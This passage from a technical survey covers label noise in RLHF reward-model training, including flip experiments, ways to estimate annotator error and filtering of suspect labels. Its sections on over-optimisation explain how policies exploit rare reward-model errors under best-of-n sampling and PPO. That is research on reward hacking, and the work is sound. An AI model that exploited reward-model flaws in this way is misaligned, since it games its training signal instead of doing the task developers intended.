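Unlike attenuation, memorisation increases the reward margins. Once a reward model orders every training pair as recorded, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss on every pair, so the margins keep growing as long as training continues. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this for their own losses, which use graded labels such as "slightly better", and the same argument holds for the Bradley-Terry loss. A memorised wrong label can therefore give the model a strong preference for the worse response, rather than just weakening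 a preference as it would if averaged with other labels.

The training loss can show that a reward model has memorised wrong labels. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, a model that has learned every true preference agrees with only about 80% of the labels, and its average loss can't fall below 0.50. A lower training loss means the model has fitted some of the wrong labels. On new pairs with the same noise, a model that always predicts the right winner by a reward margin of 4 has an average loss of 0.82, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each response a 50% chance of winning.

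How much reward models memorise seems to depend on how they are trained. The InstructGPT team found that theirs tended to overfit after a single pass. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that theirs did not memorise wrong labels, because performance on the training set fell as they added noise. When they made every label random, training performance barely improved over five passes, which is good evidence against wholesale memorisation. But with clean data, the model predicted the exact preference level for 60% of training pairs and only 30% of test pairs, which suggests some memorisation.

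Confident mistakes are common even without added noise. On RewardBench, a benchmark of good and bad answers to the same prompts, Afsharrad and colleagues' standard Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors. Their average margin was 3.8, which corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong answer, and the largest margins were about 20. The best ordinal model, which used the strength of each preference, made 282 errors with an average margin of 0.5. The smaller margins are harder to interpret than the lower error count, because the ordinal training penalised large thresholds between preference levels and may have shrunk all the rewards.

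### Experiments that add noise to a reward model's data

Researchers usually study label noise by flipping some labels in an existing dataset and retraining. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets of pairwise preferences and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance "remains unaffected" until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped.

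Their figures are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their clean accuracy. On two of the datasets, UltraFeedback and LMSYS, every model kept at least 92%. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the base 7-billion-parameter model kept 78.9%. These percentages understate the damage, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's clean accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave about 55%, and the model would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

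Added flips also come on top of the errors that the dataset already contains. If the original flip rate is ε₀ and the researchers flip a further share ε₁ at random, the combined rate ε satisfies

$$1-2\varepsilon = (1-2\varepsilon_0)(1-2\varepsilon_1)$$

so adding 30% to an original 20% gives 38%. Shen and colleagues saw predictions on HH-RLHF and LMSYS collapse towards 50% faster than on the other datasets and suggest that HH-RLHF may have been noisier to begin with.

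Redundant data explains some of the tolerance. Under the rule that noise multiplies the data needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped carries about as much information as a clean one 16% of its size. Shen and colleagues found that reward models needed only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of their full accuracy, so flipping 30% of labels might be expected to lower accuracy by around 5%. It actually fell by between 7% and 21%. The rule is only approximate, but the gap suggests that wrong labels did some harm beyond reducing the information in the dataset, and memorisation is a plausible cause.

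Confidence changed more than accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the better response would win moved towards 0.5 for every dataset and model size, consistent with the attenuation formula. At a 30% flip rate, a model that has learned the recorded win rates gives no response more than a 70% chance of winning.

Flipping labels made the reward models better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual win rate. For UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced the error on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. Presumably the original model was overconfident and the noise corrected it. Better calibration doesn't make the noisy model more useful, since,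 as Shen and colleagues note, a model that gives every response a 50% chance has a calibration error of zero.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a similar test on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses on a seven-level scale from much worse to much better, with equal in the middle. They replaced some labels with randomly chosen levels. Three of the seven levels favour the wrong response, so replacing a label reverses a clear preference only about 43% of the time.

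| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approx.) | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Making half the labels random produced a flip rate of only about 21%, plus some false ties, and the model trained on them lost nearly nine points on RewardBench. With a quarter of the labels random, the RewardBench average fell by about four points, which may be chance, and the paper describes this performance as matching the clean result. In another test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level. RewardBench averages ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% depending on how many labels they moved, and the score was highest when they moved all of them. This noise was much milder, because moving a label by one level can turn a slight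 preference into a tie but never reverses a preference.

There is also theory on what happens when preferences are unclear. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study regret, the true reward lost by picking the response that the learned model scores highest instead of the best one. They describe the clarity of preferences by a number α between 0 and 1, where a higher α means that fewer prompts have a best response that only narrowly beats another. If E is the squared error of the learned reward, they prove that

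$$\text{regret} \le c\, E^{\,1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

for some constant c. With no assumption about clarity, the exponent is 1/3, and halving the bound requires cutting the squared error to an eighth. At α = 0.5 a quarter is enough, and as α approaches 1 a half is enough. The reason is that a small error in the reward changes which response comes first only if the top two were close. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that ambiguous data always leads to worse choices.

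Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with two possible actions and about 16,000 training comparisons. For 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true win probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share replaced and varied more between runs. They call this ambiguity, but they drew the new probabilities without regard to which action was better, so each affected label was effectively a coin toss. This is equivalent to flipping 5% to 40% of all labels at random. Ambiguity between responses of nearly equal quality would be less of a problem, since choosing the worse one would add little regret.

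### Effects on the trained policy

Wrong labels have sometimes mattered more for the policy than these accuracy figures suggest. In 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that used language models in place of human annotators. In their first version, GPT-4 labelled every pair with one prompt and agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, but policies trained on its labels behaved differently from policies trained on human labels, especially in over-optimisation. They then created 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts and flipped 25% of the labels at random. This version reproduced the over-optimisation that occurs with human feedback.

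A developer who tested a training method only on the cleaner labels could therefore have badly underestimated how soon over-optimisation sets in. However, Dubois and colleagues introduced the varied annotators at the same time as the random flips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flips. They left the flips out when evaluating finished policies, since uniform noise pulls win rates towards 50% without changing which policy wins more often. With 25% of labels flipped, a true win rate of 55% would appear as 52.5%.

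Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested flipped labels separately. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the source of true quality to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained smaller reward models on two versions of the data, one clean and one with 25% of labels reversed. They optimised a policy against these models using PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, with n as high as 12,500.

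Over-optimisation also occurred with clean labels, so noise isn't its only cause, but noise made it harder to prevent. The researchers combined the scores of five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. With best-of-n sampling, averaging the five scores prevented over-optimisation when the labels were clean but not when 25% were wrong. Two methods that were more cautious, taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, prevented it in both cases. Using five models instead of one improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

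With PPO and noisy labels, a single reward model needed a drift penalty of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which considerably reduced the policy's final quality. The two cautious ensembles needed only 0.01. Coste and colleagues also found that the five models disagreed much more from the start when their labels were noisy. When PPO optimised the average score, disagreement rose a further 2.5 times during training, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that some of the models overrated.

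Ensembles can probably do little about shared bias, because five reward models trained on the same biased labels would all learn the bias, so their scores would not differ because of it. The experiment could not test this, since its only wrong labels were random flips.

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured the effect over a wider range of flip rates in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, to improve a small model at summarising posts and answering users. A larger reward model supplied the true labels and judged the results. They measured how often the trained policy's output beat that of the model before preference training.

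Up to a flip rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of noise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the starting model more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%, but did worse than it at 50%. The data requirement follows a similar pattern. At a flip rate of ε, it is 1/(1 − 2ε)² times the clean amount, which is about 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. A fixed dataset that is large enough for moderate noise can therefore quickly become too small as noise rises.

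Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that affect close pairs more than easy ones. At the same overall flip rate, all three did similar harm. This is surprising, because confusing two nearly equal summaries should matter less than preferring a terrible one. The win rate may be too crude to show the difference, as it counts narrow and large wins equally. Stronger regularisation, through a heavier drift penalty or randomly switching off parts of the network during training, generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

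These experiments are fairly old, and their policies had at most 7 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion, and Gao and colleagues used one with 770 million. Later systems may tolerate noise better or exploit it more effectively, so the thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

### Why accuracy can hold while the policy gets worse

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses has the higher score, but PPO also uses the size of the difference. With a drift penalty of weight β, the ideal policy is

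$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce a good response and a bad one, with a true margin of 3 between them, and β is 1. Training on the true rewards makes the policy choose the good one 95% of the time. A flip rate of 20% reduces the margin to 1.22, and the policy chooses the good response only 77% of the time, although the reward model's accuracy on the pair hasn't changed.

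A developer can partly compensate by lowering β. Dividing β by about 2.5 restores the policy's behaviour on the pair with a margin of 3, but it makes the policy treat a true margin of 1 as though it were 1.4. The reward model also contains errors from limited data or memorised labels. Label noise weakens the signal from real preferences but not these errors, and a lower β magnifies both.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) cites two earlier results on the same problem. Skalse and colleagues (2023) showed that accuracy on held-out preferences can't distinguish reward models that are easy to optimise against from those that are hard. Razin and colleagues (2025) showed that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give such similar scores that the policy learns very slowly. As Kim and Choi describe them, neither result is specifically about label noise, but attenuation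 from label noise can make scores too similar.

The more serious difference is that a benchmark samples responses, while optimisation searches for the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but has an odd feature that makes the reward model score it above any response without that feature. About 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs contain such a response, so the effect on accuracy is too small to notice. Best-of-16 sampling would select such a response 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 63% of the time, and best-of-12,500 almost every time.

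Random label flips are likely to teach a reward model to favour some rare features that make responses worse. Suppose such a feature distinguishes the two responses in only three training pairs. If 20% of labels are flipped, there is about a 10% chance that the response with the feature is labelled as better in at least two of those pairs. Among a thousand such features, this would happen to about a hundred. For a feature that distinguishes the responses in 30 pairs, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is less than one in a thousand. The reward model therefore still learns common preferences, which keeps its accuracy high, but it makes errors on rare features that a benchmark seldom includes and a policy can find. Training on a larger dataset with the same flip rate would help with these errors, but not with those caused by shared bias.

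Noise in the test labels also hides some of the damage. A reward model with a true accuracy of a scores ε + (1 − 2ε)a on labels with a flip rate of ε. With 20% of test labels wrong, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 74% to 68%. This affects tests on held-out human preferences, such as Shen and colleagues' evaluation sets, more than tests on pairs whose answers people have checked carefully.

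### What flipped pairs leave out

None of these noise experiments used rankings. Shen and colleagues, Coste and colleagues, and Dubois and colleagues flipped the labels of separate pairs at random, and Afsharrad and colleagues replaced graded labels on separate pairs. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, enough for a ranking with 28 pairs, but grouped them into four separate pairs. Choi and colleagues' robotics experiment came closest, flipping a simulated judge's answers while sorting clips into lists.

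Randomly flipping the pairwise labels from a ranking would not reproduce a labeler's errors, because it would create contradictions that no ranking contains. For any three responses, independent flips turn a consistent order into a loop with probability ε(1 − ε), which is 21% at a flip rate of 30%. At that rate, a list of nine responses would have nearly 18 loops on average. Such contradictions push a reward model toward lower confidence, whereas the wrong labels from one misplaced response are all consistent with one another.

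For this reason, a reward model that tolerates 30% random flips may not tolerate rankings in which 30% of the pairs are wrong. Errors that move a whole response up or down the ranking seem more likely to teach the model to favour whatever feature misled the labeler. None of the experiments above compared these errors with random flips at the same flip rate, so how much worse they are for the policy is unknown.

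The average flip rate could also exaggerate the harm. Labelers who pick the best of nine responses correctly but order the other eight at random have a flip rate of 39%. If their errors were spread evenly over all the pairs, the developer would need about 20 times as much data to compensate. But in these rankings every comparison with the best response is correct, so a reward model could learn to recognise the best response almost as well as from clean rankings. It would learn nothing about how to order the rest, so it would be of little help in training a policy that so far produces only mediocre and bad responses.

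## Estimating how many labels are wrong

Nobody has the correct answers for real preference data, so researchers have to estimate how many labels are wrong, unlike in experiments where they reverse a known share of the labels, such as 20%. The simplest way is to have two people label the same pairs and see how often they agree.

If both people err independently at a rate of ε, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate p is therefore

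$$p = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2p-1}}{2}$$

Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who ranked InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 16.4%. A separate group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which gives 13.1%. It would be odd if the unscreened group were more accurate. They may have judged easier pairs or had more similar tastes, either of which would lower the estimated flip rate even if they were no more accurate.

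### A check with three labels

Testing the formula's assumptions requires at least three labels per pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 16.8%.

If each labeler independently errs with probability ε = 16.8%, the probability that at least two of three are wrong, making the majority wrong, is 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or 7.5%. If a researcher errs at the same 16.8% rate, the researcher and the majority are both right in 76.9% of cases and both wrong in 1.3%, so they should agree 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found 77% agreement, up from 72% for single labels.

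This is a good match, but it doesn't prove that every pair has the same flip rate. If half the pairs had a flip rate of 10% and the other half 26%, single labels would also agree with researchers 72% of the time and majority votes 77%. The rise to 77% does rule out a more extreme mixture, in which 44% of pairs are so clear that everyone agrees and the other 56% are coin tosses. That mixture would also give 72% agreement for single labels, but taking a majority vote wouldn't raise it.

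When some pairs are harder than others, the formula underestimates the average flip rate. If no pair has a flip rate above one half, the average lies between the formula's estimate and 1 − p. It equals 1 − p when every pair has a flip rate of either zero or one half.

| Labels | Agreement | ε if all pairs are equally hard | Highest possible average ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 16.4% | 27.4% |
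| InstructGPT, separate labelers | 77.3% | 13.1% | 22.7% |
| Reddit summaries, labelers | 72% | 16.8% | 28% |
| Research reports, three experts (2026) | 71.4% | 17.3% | 28.6% |

In the summary project, agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. If labelers and researchers were equally accurate, those figures imply flip rates of 23% and 8%. Each of the hardest pairs consisted of two varied summaries from the same trained policy, so a developer who collects new labels on a policy's own outputs should expect more disagreement than in the first round. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons where either the labeler or the researcher was indifferent, so these figures probably understate the difficulty of the full set.

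### Why agreement alone can't identify errors

Near-ties can produce this much disagreement without any mistakes. If two people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare four responses with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, they will agree on 71.8% of the pairs on average, almost the same rate as InstructGPT's training labelers. A developer who put 16% into the attenuation formula as the slip rate would therefore count near-ties twice.

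Differences of taste can also produce the same figures. If nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair a random 16.4% of people prefer the response that the majority likes less, agreement is again 72.6%. Taking the majority of three labels then improves agreement by the same amount as if those people had made mistakes. The test with three labels therefore supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that the minority labels are errors.

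Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Many disagreements may therefore have come from details that one person had missed. However, colleagues can also persuade each other for other reasons, and the comparisons they chose to discuss may not have been typical.

Shared bias makes the estimate too low. If every labeler overrates confident answers, they will agree on those answers, and the formula will count their agreement as accuracy.

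### Measuring agreement between whole rankings

Kendall's tau compares only two rankings at a time. When more than two people rank the same list, researchers can average tau over every pair of people or use Kendall's W, which measures how far the responses' total ranks spread out. With m people, K responses and R_i as the sum of the ranks that response i receives,

$$W = \frac{12}{m^2(K^3-K)} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(R_i - \frac{m(K+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

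If everyone gives the same ranking, W is 1. If the total ranks are all equal, W is 0.

Suppose three labelers rank four responses as A B C D, A C B D and B A D C. The rank sums are 4 for A, 6 for B, 9 for C and 11 for D, so W is 0.64. The three values of tau are 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which average 0.33. W is much higher partly because its chance level is 1/m for m labelers, or 0.33 here, while the chance level of tau is 0. A project that compares W between groups of different sizes should correct for this. The usual correction, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), gives 0.47 here, which is the average Spearman correlation between pairs of labelers, another standard measure of how well two rankings match.

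Neither tau nor W is a model of how the errors arise. The Mallows model, which Colin Mallows proposed in 1957, assumes that there is a central order and that rankings become less likely the more pairs they reverse. If d is the number of pairs that a ranking reverses relative to the central order, then

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The dispersion parameter φ ranges from 0, where everyone gives the central order, to 1, where every order is equally likely. Some researchers write φ as e^{−θ} and report θ instead, in which case higher values mean less noise.

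To fit the model, one first finds the central order, which is the order that disagrees with the labelers' lists on the fewest pairs in total. In the example this is A B C D, and the three labelers reverse 0, 1 and 2 of its pairs, an average of 1. One then picks the φ that makes the model reverse one pair per list on average, which is about 0.31. With this φ, the model predicts that labelers reverse neighbouring responses 24% of the time, responses two places apart 12% of the time, and the first and last responses 5% of the time. These rates are probably too low, because the central order is chosen to fit the same three lists and so matches them better than the true order would.

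The Mallows model is more realistic than a single flip rate because labelers confuse adjacent responses more often than responses far apart in the ranking. But it assumes that adjacent responses are equally easy to confuse at the top and bottom of a list, so it can't capture noise that varies by position. A generalised version has a separate dispersion parameter φ for each position, but it still can't be used to distinguish careless ranking from responses that are nearly tied in quality.

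### Estimating each annotator's reliability

The agreement formula can be extended to people with different flip rates. For annotators i and j, the agreement rate satisfies

$$2p_{ij} - 1 = (1-2\varepsilon_i)(1-2\varepsilon_j)$$

The agreement rate between two annotators gives one equation, which isn't enough to tell who is less reliable. Three annotators form three pairs, and their agreement rates give enough equations to solve for all three flip rates. If the first annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the others agree with each other 52% of the time, the first is wrong 10% of the time and the others are each wrong 40% of the time.

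On one subset of the summary data, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (plus or minus 2 points), while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (plus or minus 4). If these rates are taken literally, the same calculation gives flip rates of 10% for labelers and 16% for researchers. The margins of error are wide enough for both groups to be equally accurate, but the researchers' choices clearly weren't error-free.

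For larger groups, the usual method is one that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Applied to pairwise comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each pair as a first guess.
2. Estimate each annotator's flip rate from how often they contradict the current guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, weighting each annotator's vote by ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

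Suppose an annotator with 90% accuracy prefers A, and two with 60% accuracy prefer B. A majority vote would choose B. The Dawid-Skene method gives odds of 9 to 1 for A from the first annotator and 1.5 to 1 for B from each of the others. The combined odds are 4 to 1 that A is better, a probability of 80%. The full method also estimates a separate rate for each kind of error, so it can identify someone who favours whichever response appears first.

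Dawid-Skene assumes that annotators' errors are independent and that all pairs are equally hard. As a result, an annotator who is given difficult pairs or has unusual tastes will look careless. A group of annotators with a shared bias will look accurate, and the model will give their labels more weight.

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, allows for differences in difficulty by adding annotator reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. If annotator k has reliability η_k, the probability that they choose A over B is

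$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_k)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

where Δ is A's reward minus B's. An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η = 0.5 guesses, and one with η = 0 reverses every choice. Fitting starts with provisional rewards, estimates each person's reliability from them, then updates the rewards using those reliabilities, and continues until both settle.

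Easy pairs provide most of the information about reliability. At a margin of 4, a perfectly reliable annotator chooses the better response 98% of the time, so one who chooses it 80% of the time has an η of about 0.81. At a margin of 0.5, the same two annotators would choose it 62% and 58% of the time, a difference that would take many labels to detect. Crowd-BT can also compare annotators who never labelled the same pair, if other comparisons connect the responses they judged.

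Both methods assume that labels are independent, but labels from the same ranking are correlated. One misplaced response can produce several wrong labels, which the methods count as separate errors. This can make a careful labeler look unreliable, and the methods will overstate the certainty of that estimate.

### Hidden test items

Developers can also mix in pairs whose answers they already know. Annotators can't tell which pairs are tests, and their error rate on the tests directly estimates ε. Stiennon and colleagues used a related method, drawing about 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. They also labeled some comparisons themselves to measure how often each labeler agreed with them.

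Estimating one labeler's flip rate reliably takes many test items. For a labeler with a true flip rate of 16%, 50 items give a standard error of about five percentage points, so a careful labeler and a poor one could easily get similar scores. Narrowing the 95% margin of error to five points takes about 200 items.

The answer key can also contain errors. If the researcher who wrote it has a flip rate of 16%, a perfect labeler will match it only 84% of the time. Developers can avoid this by choosing pairs with obvious answers, but those mainly test whether labelers are paying attention, and someone who passes them all may still be bad at judging between two good responses.

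### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question can help to separate slips from stable differences of taste, which should survive a retest. Suppose a person's settled view differs from the majority's with probability t, and their recorded answer differs from their settled view with probability s. The two rates then combine in the same way as original and added flips:

$$1-2\varepsilon = (1-2t)(1-2s)$$

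If the InstructGPT labelers had repeated their own answers 85% of the time (an illustrative figure), s would be 8.2%. Given the overall rate of 16.4%, t would then be about 9.8%, so stable differences would cause slightly more of the disagreement than inconsistency. In practice, labelers' memory of their first answers would make s look too small, and s would include near-ties as well as slips.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of inconsistency in two datasets of 100-point ratings. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. They used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms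 were inconsistent.

These headline figures need care. The average difference over all the PRISM pairs was 23.7 points, which is possible only if the inconsistent fifth differed by nearly 60 points on average. That is hard to reconcile with the 44 exact repeats among them, which differed by an average of 35. The PluriHarms pairs came from 100 people but only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues thought that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a large difference between those ratings may be correct.

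The breakdown of PluriHarms is more informative. For the three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. For the other four pairs, people put the prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. This is the closest figure to a flip rate, although the researchers decided which order was correct and the count excludes smaller reversals.

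Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the 44 exact repeats in PRISM. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people form on the spot, depending on what they notice. They selected these cases because the ratings disagreed, so the results don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

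Inconsistent people rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased in one direction rather than random. That may be right, but the scale could cause some of the pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look both strict and very consistent. Inattention doesn't seem to explain all the inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks.

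Asking annotators the same question twice doesn't reveal whether they consistently apply different criteria. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean supportive will both pass a retest but still disagree with each other. Ratings may also drift without changing anyone's order of preference, so Ghafouri and colleagues' figures can't be converted directly into a rate of wrong comparisons or rankings.

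### Comparing answers in two formats

Collecting preferences in two formats can test whether they depend on how the question is asked. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices between pairs for the same chatbot responses. They compared the preferences implied by the ratings with the direct choices, allowing "equal" in both formats. They report conflict rates of 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5 in the introduction, but the two figures are reversed in their results tables.

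In most of these conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. This happened in 45% of the 500 human comparisons, while the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. A seven-level scale makes ties common, and people gave many responses the top score, so some of the conflict comes from the scale being too coarse.

However, the 14.2% understates the conflict between the formats, which had different winners in 34% of the comparisons where both gave a winner. If the ratings and choices had been unrelated, with the same overall shares of wins and ties, they would still have matched in 33% of all comparisons, not far below the actual 40.6%. Different people seem to have given the ratings and the choices, so these conflicts include differences of taste. The responses were also closer in quality when the formats conflicted.

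When ratings and pairwise choices disagree, it isn't clear which is wrong. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results in pairs, the model trained on pairwise choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the model trained on ratings. When people rated the results instead, the model trained on ratings did slightly better. A developer who treats one format as correct and counts every disagreement as an error in the other could therefore reach the opposite conclusion by choosing the other format as the standard.

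### Using a trained model as the judge

Repeated human labels are expensive, so some researchers estimate noise by checking how often a trained model's predictions differ from the labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training method that leaves out suspect labels, reports estimates for five well-known datasets.

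| Dataset | Samples | Share flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a software library for finding label errors. Its standard method trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, so the classifier never predicts labels it was trained on. For each label, the method averages the classifier's confidence in that label across the examples that have it. It then flags an example's label as suspect if the classifier predicts a different label with confidence above that different label's average.

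The flagged share depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the labels. Suppose a judge is right with probability a, labels are wrong with probability ε, and the two kinds of error are independent. The judge then contradicts a share D of the labels, where

$$D = a\varepsilon + (1-a)(1-\varepsilon)$$

For HH-RLHF, where D is 39%, the implied flip rate is 36% if the judge is 90% accurate and 22% if it is 70% accurate. If the judge is only 61% accurate, every label could be correct. For SHP, a judge with 52% accuracy would produce the published figure even if every label were correct. These calculations are rough because Cleanlab doesn't flag every label that its classifier contradicts, but they show how much of the estimate may come from the judge's errors.

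The format of the data may explain much of the gap between HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples that Pan and colleagues list, and their reward models score one response at a time. The classifier therefore probably had to predict whether a response had won without seeing the response it was compared with, so a good response that lost to a better one would look mislabeled.

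A perfect judge who sees only one response from each pair would contradict 25% of the labels even if every label were correct. A response that is better than 70% of the alternatives, for example, wins 70% of its comparisons, so a judge who predicts that it will win is wrong 30% of the time. Averaging this error rate over responses of all qualities gives 25%.

HelpSteer's labels are scores for individual responses, so this problem doesn't affect its classifier. For their training experiments, Pan and colleagues converted the scores in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into two classes, above the median or not. If they did the same for the noise estimates, the low figures measure how predictable those classes are, not how often people choose the worse of two responses. A classifier can also learn any consistent bias in the labels, such as a preference for long answers, and then won't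 flag the errors that bias causes. These results are therefore weak evidence that HH-RLHF has eleven times as many wrong labels as HelpSteer.

### Labels that contradict a known reward

Using simulated robots seems to avoid these problems, because the simulator can calculate the true reward. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked human preferences between clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen against this reward. The preferences contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other.

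Yang and colleagues describe these labels, 60% of which contradict the reward, as exceptionally noisy. Random choices would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time, so carelessness can't explain the higher rate unless the sample was very small. The labelers may have been judging something other than what the reward measures, such as how smoothly the hand moved. The reward may also be a poor measure of quality over a short clip.

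Training results don't settle the question. In separate tests on a simulated four-legged robot, Yang and colleagues found that performance fell sharply as the share of artificially flipped labels approached 50%. Yet their method scored 89.0 on the pen dataset with 55% contradictions, higher than both methods they compared it with. The labels may have been more useful than the contradiction rate suggests. But on the pen tasks their method also imitated the recorded behaviour, so it could have learned a good deal without the preferences.

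The much lower rate in Kompatscher and colleagues' hopping-robot experiment, 12.8% for pairs, probably owes a good deal to its simple criterion.

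## Finding and removing suspect labels

A developer who estimates that 16% of the labels are wrong still doesn't know which ones. Filtering methods score each label by how likely it seems to be wrong, then delete or reverse the labels that score above a threshold. The score usually comes from a reward model, often one trained on the same labels.

### Voting by several reward models

The best-known voting method comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. It has four steps:

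1. Train several reward models on the same pairs, each in a different random order. Wang and colleagues trained ten on HH-RLHF, each with 7 billion parameters.
2. For every pair, calculate each model's reward for the recorded winner minus its reward for the recorded loser.
3. Average these margins over the models.
4. Sort the pairs by average margin and reverse the labels at the bottom.

About 25% of the pairs had a negative average, which means that the models on average scored the recorded loser higher, even though they were trained on the opposite label.

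Wang and colleagues then split the sorted pairs into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. On held-out pairs, models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two groups made the models trained on them much better.

This result could occur even if none of the lowest 20% of labels were mistakes. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model and every pair has a margin of 1, they will still pick the weaker response 27% of the time. A model trained only on those choices will learn the reverse of what people usually prefer.

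A comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence, because the sorting did not use GPT-4. Among held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The method therefore seems good at finding labels that GPT-4 disagrees with. But 500 pairs are only about 3% of the held-out set, so this is weaker evidence about the rest of the lowest 20%.

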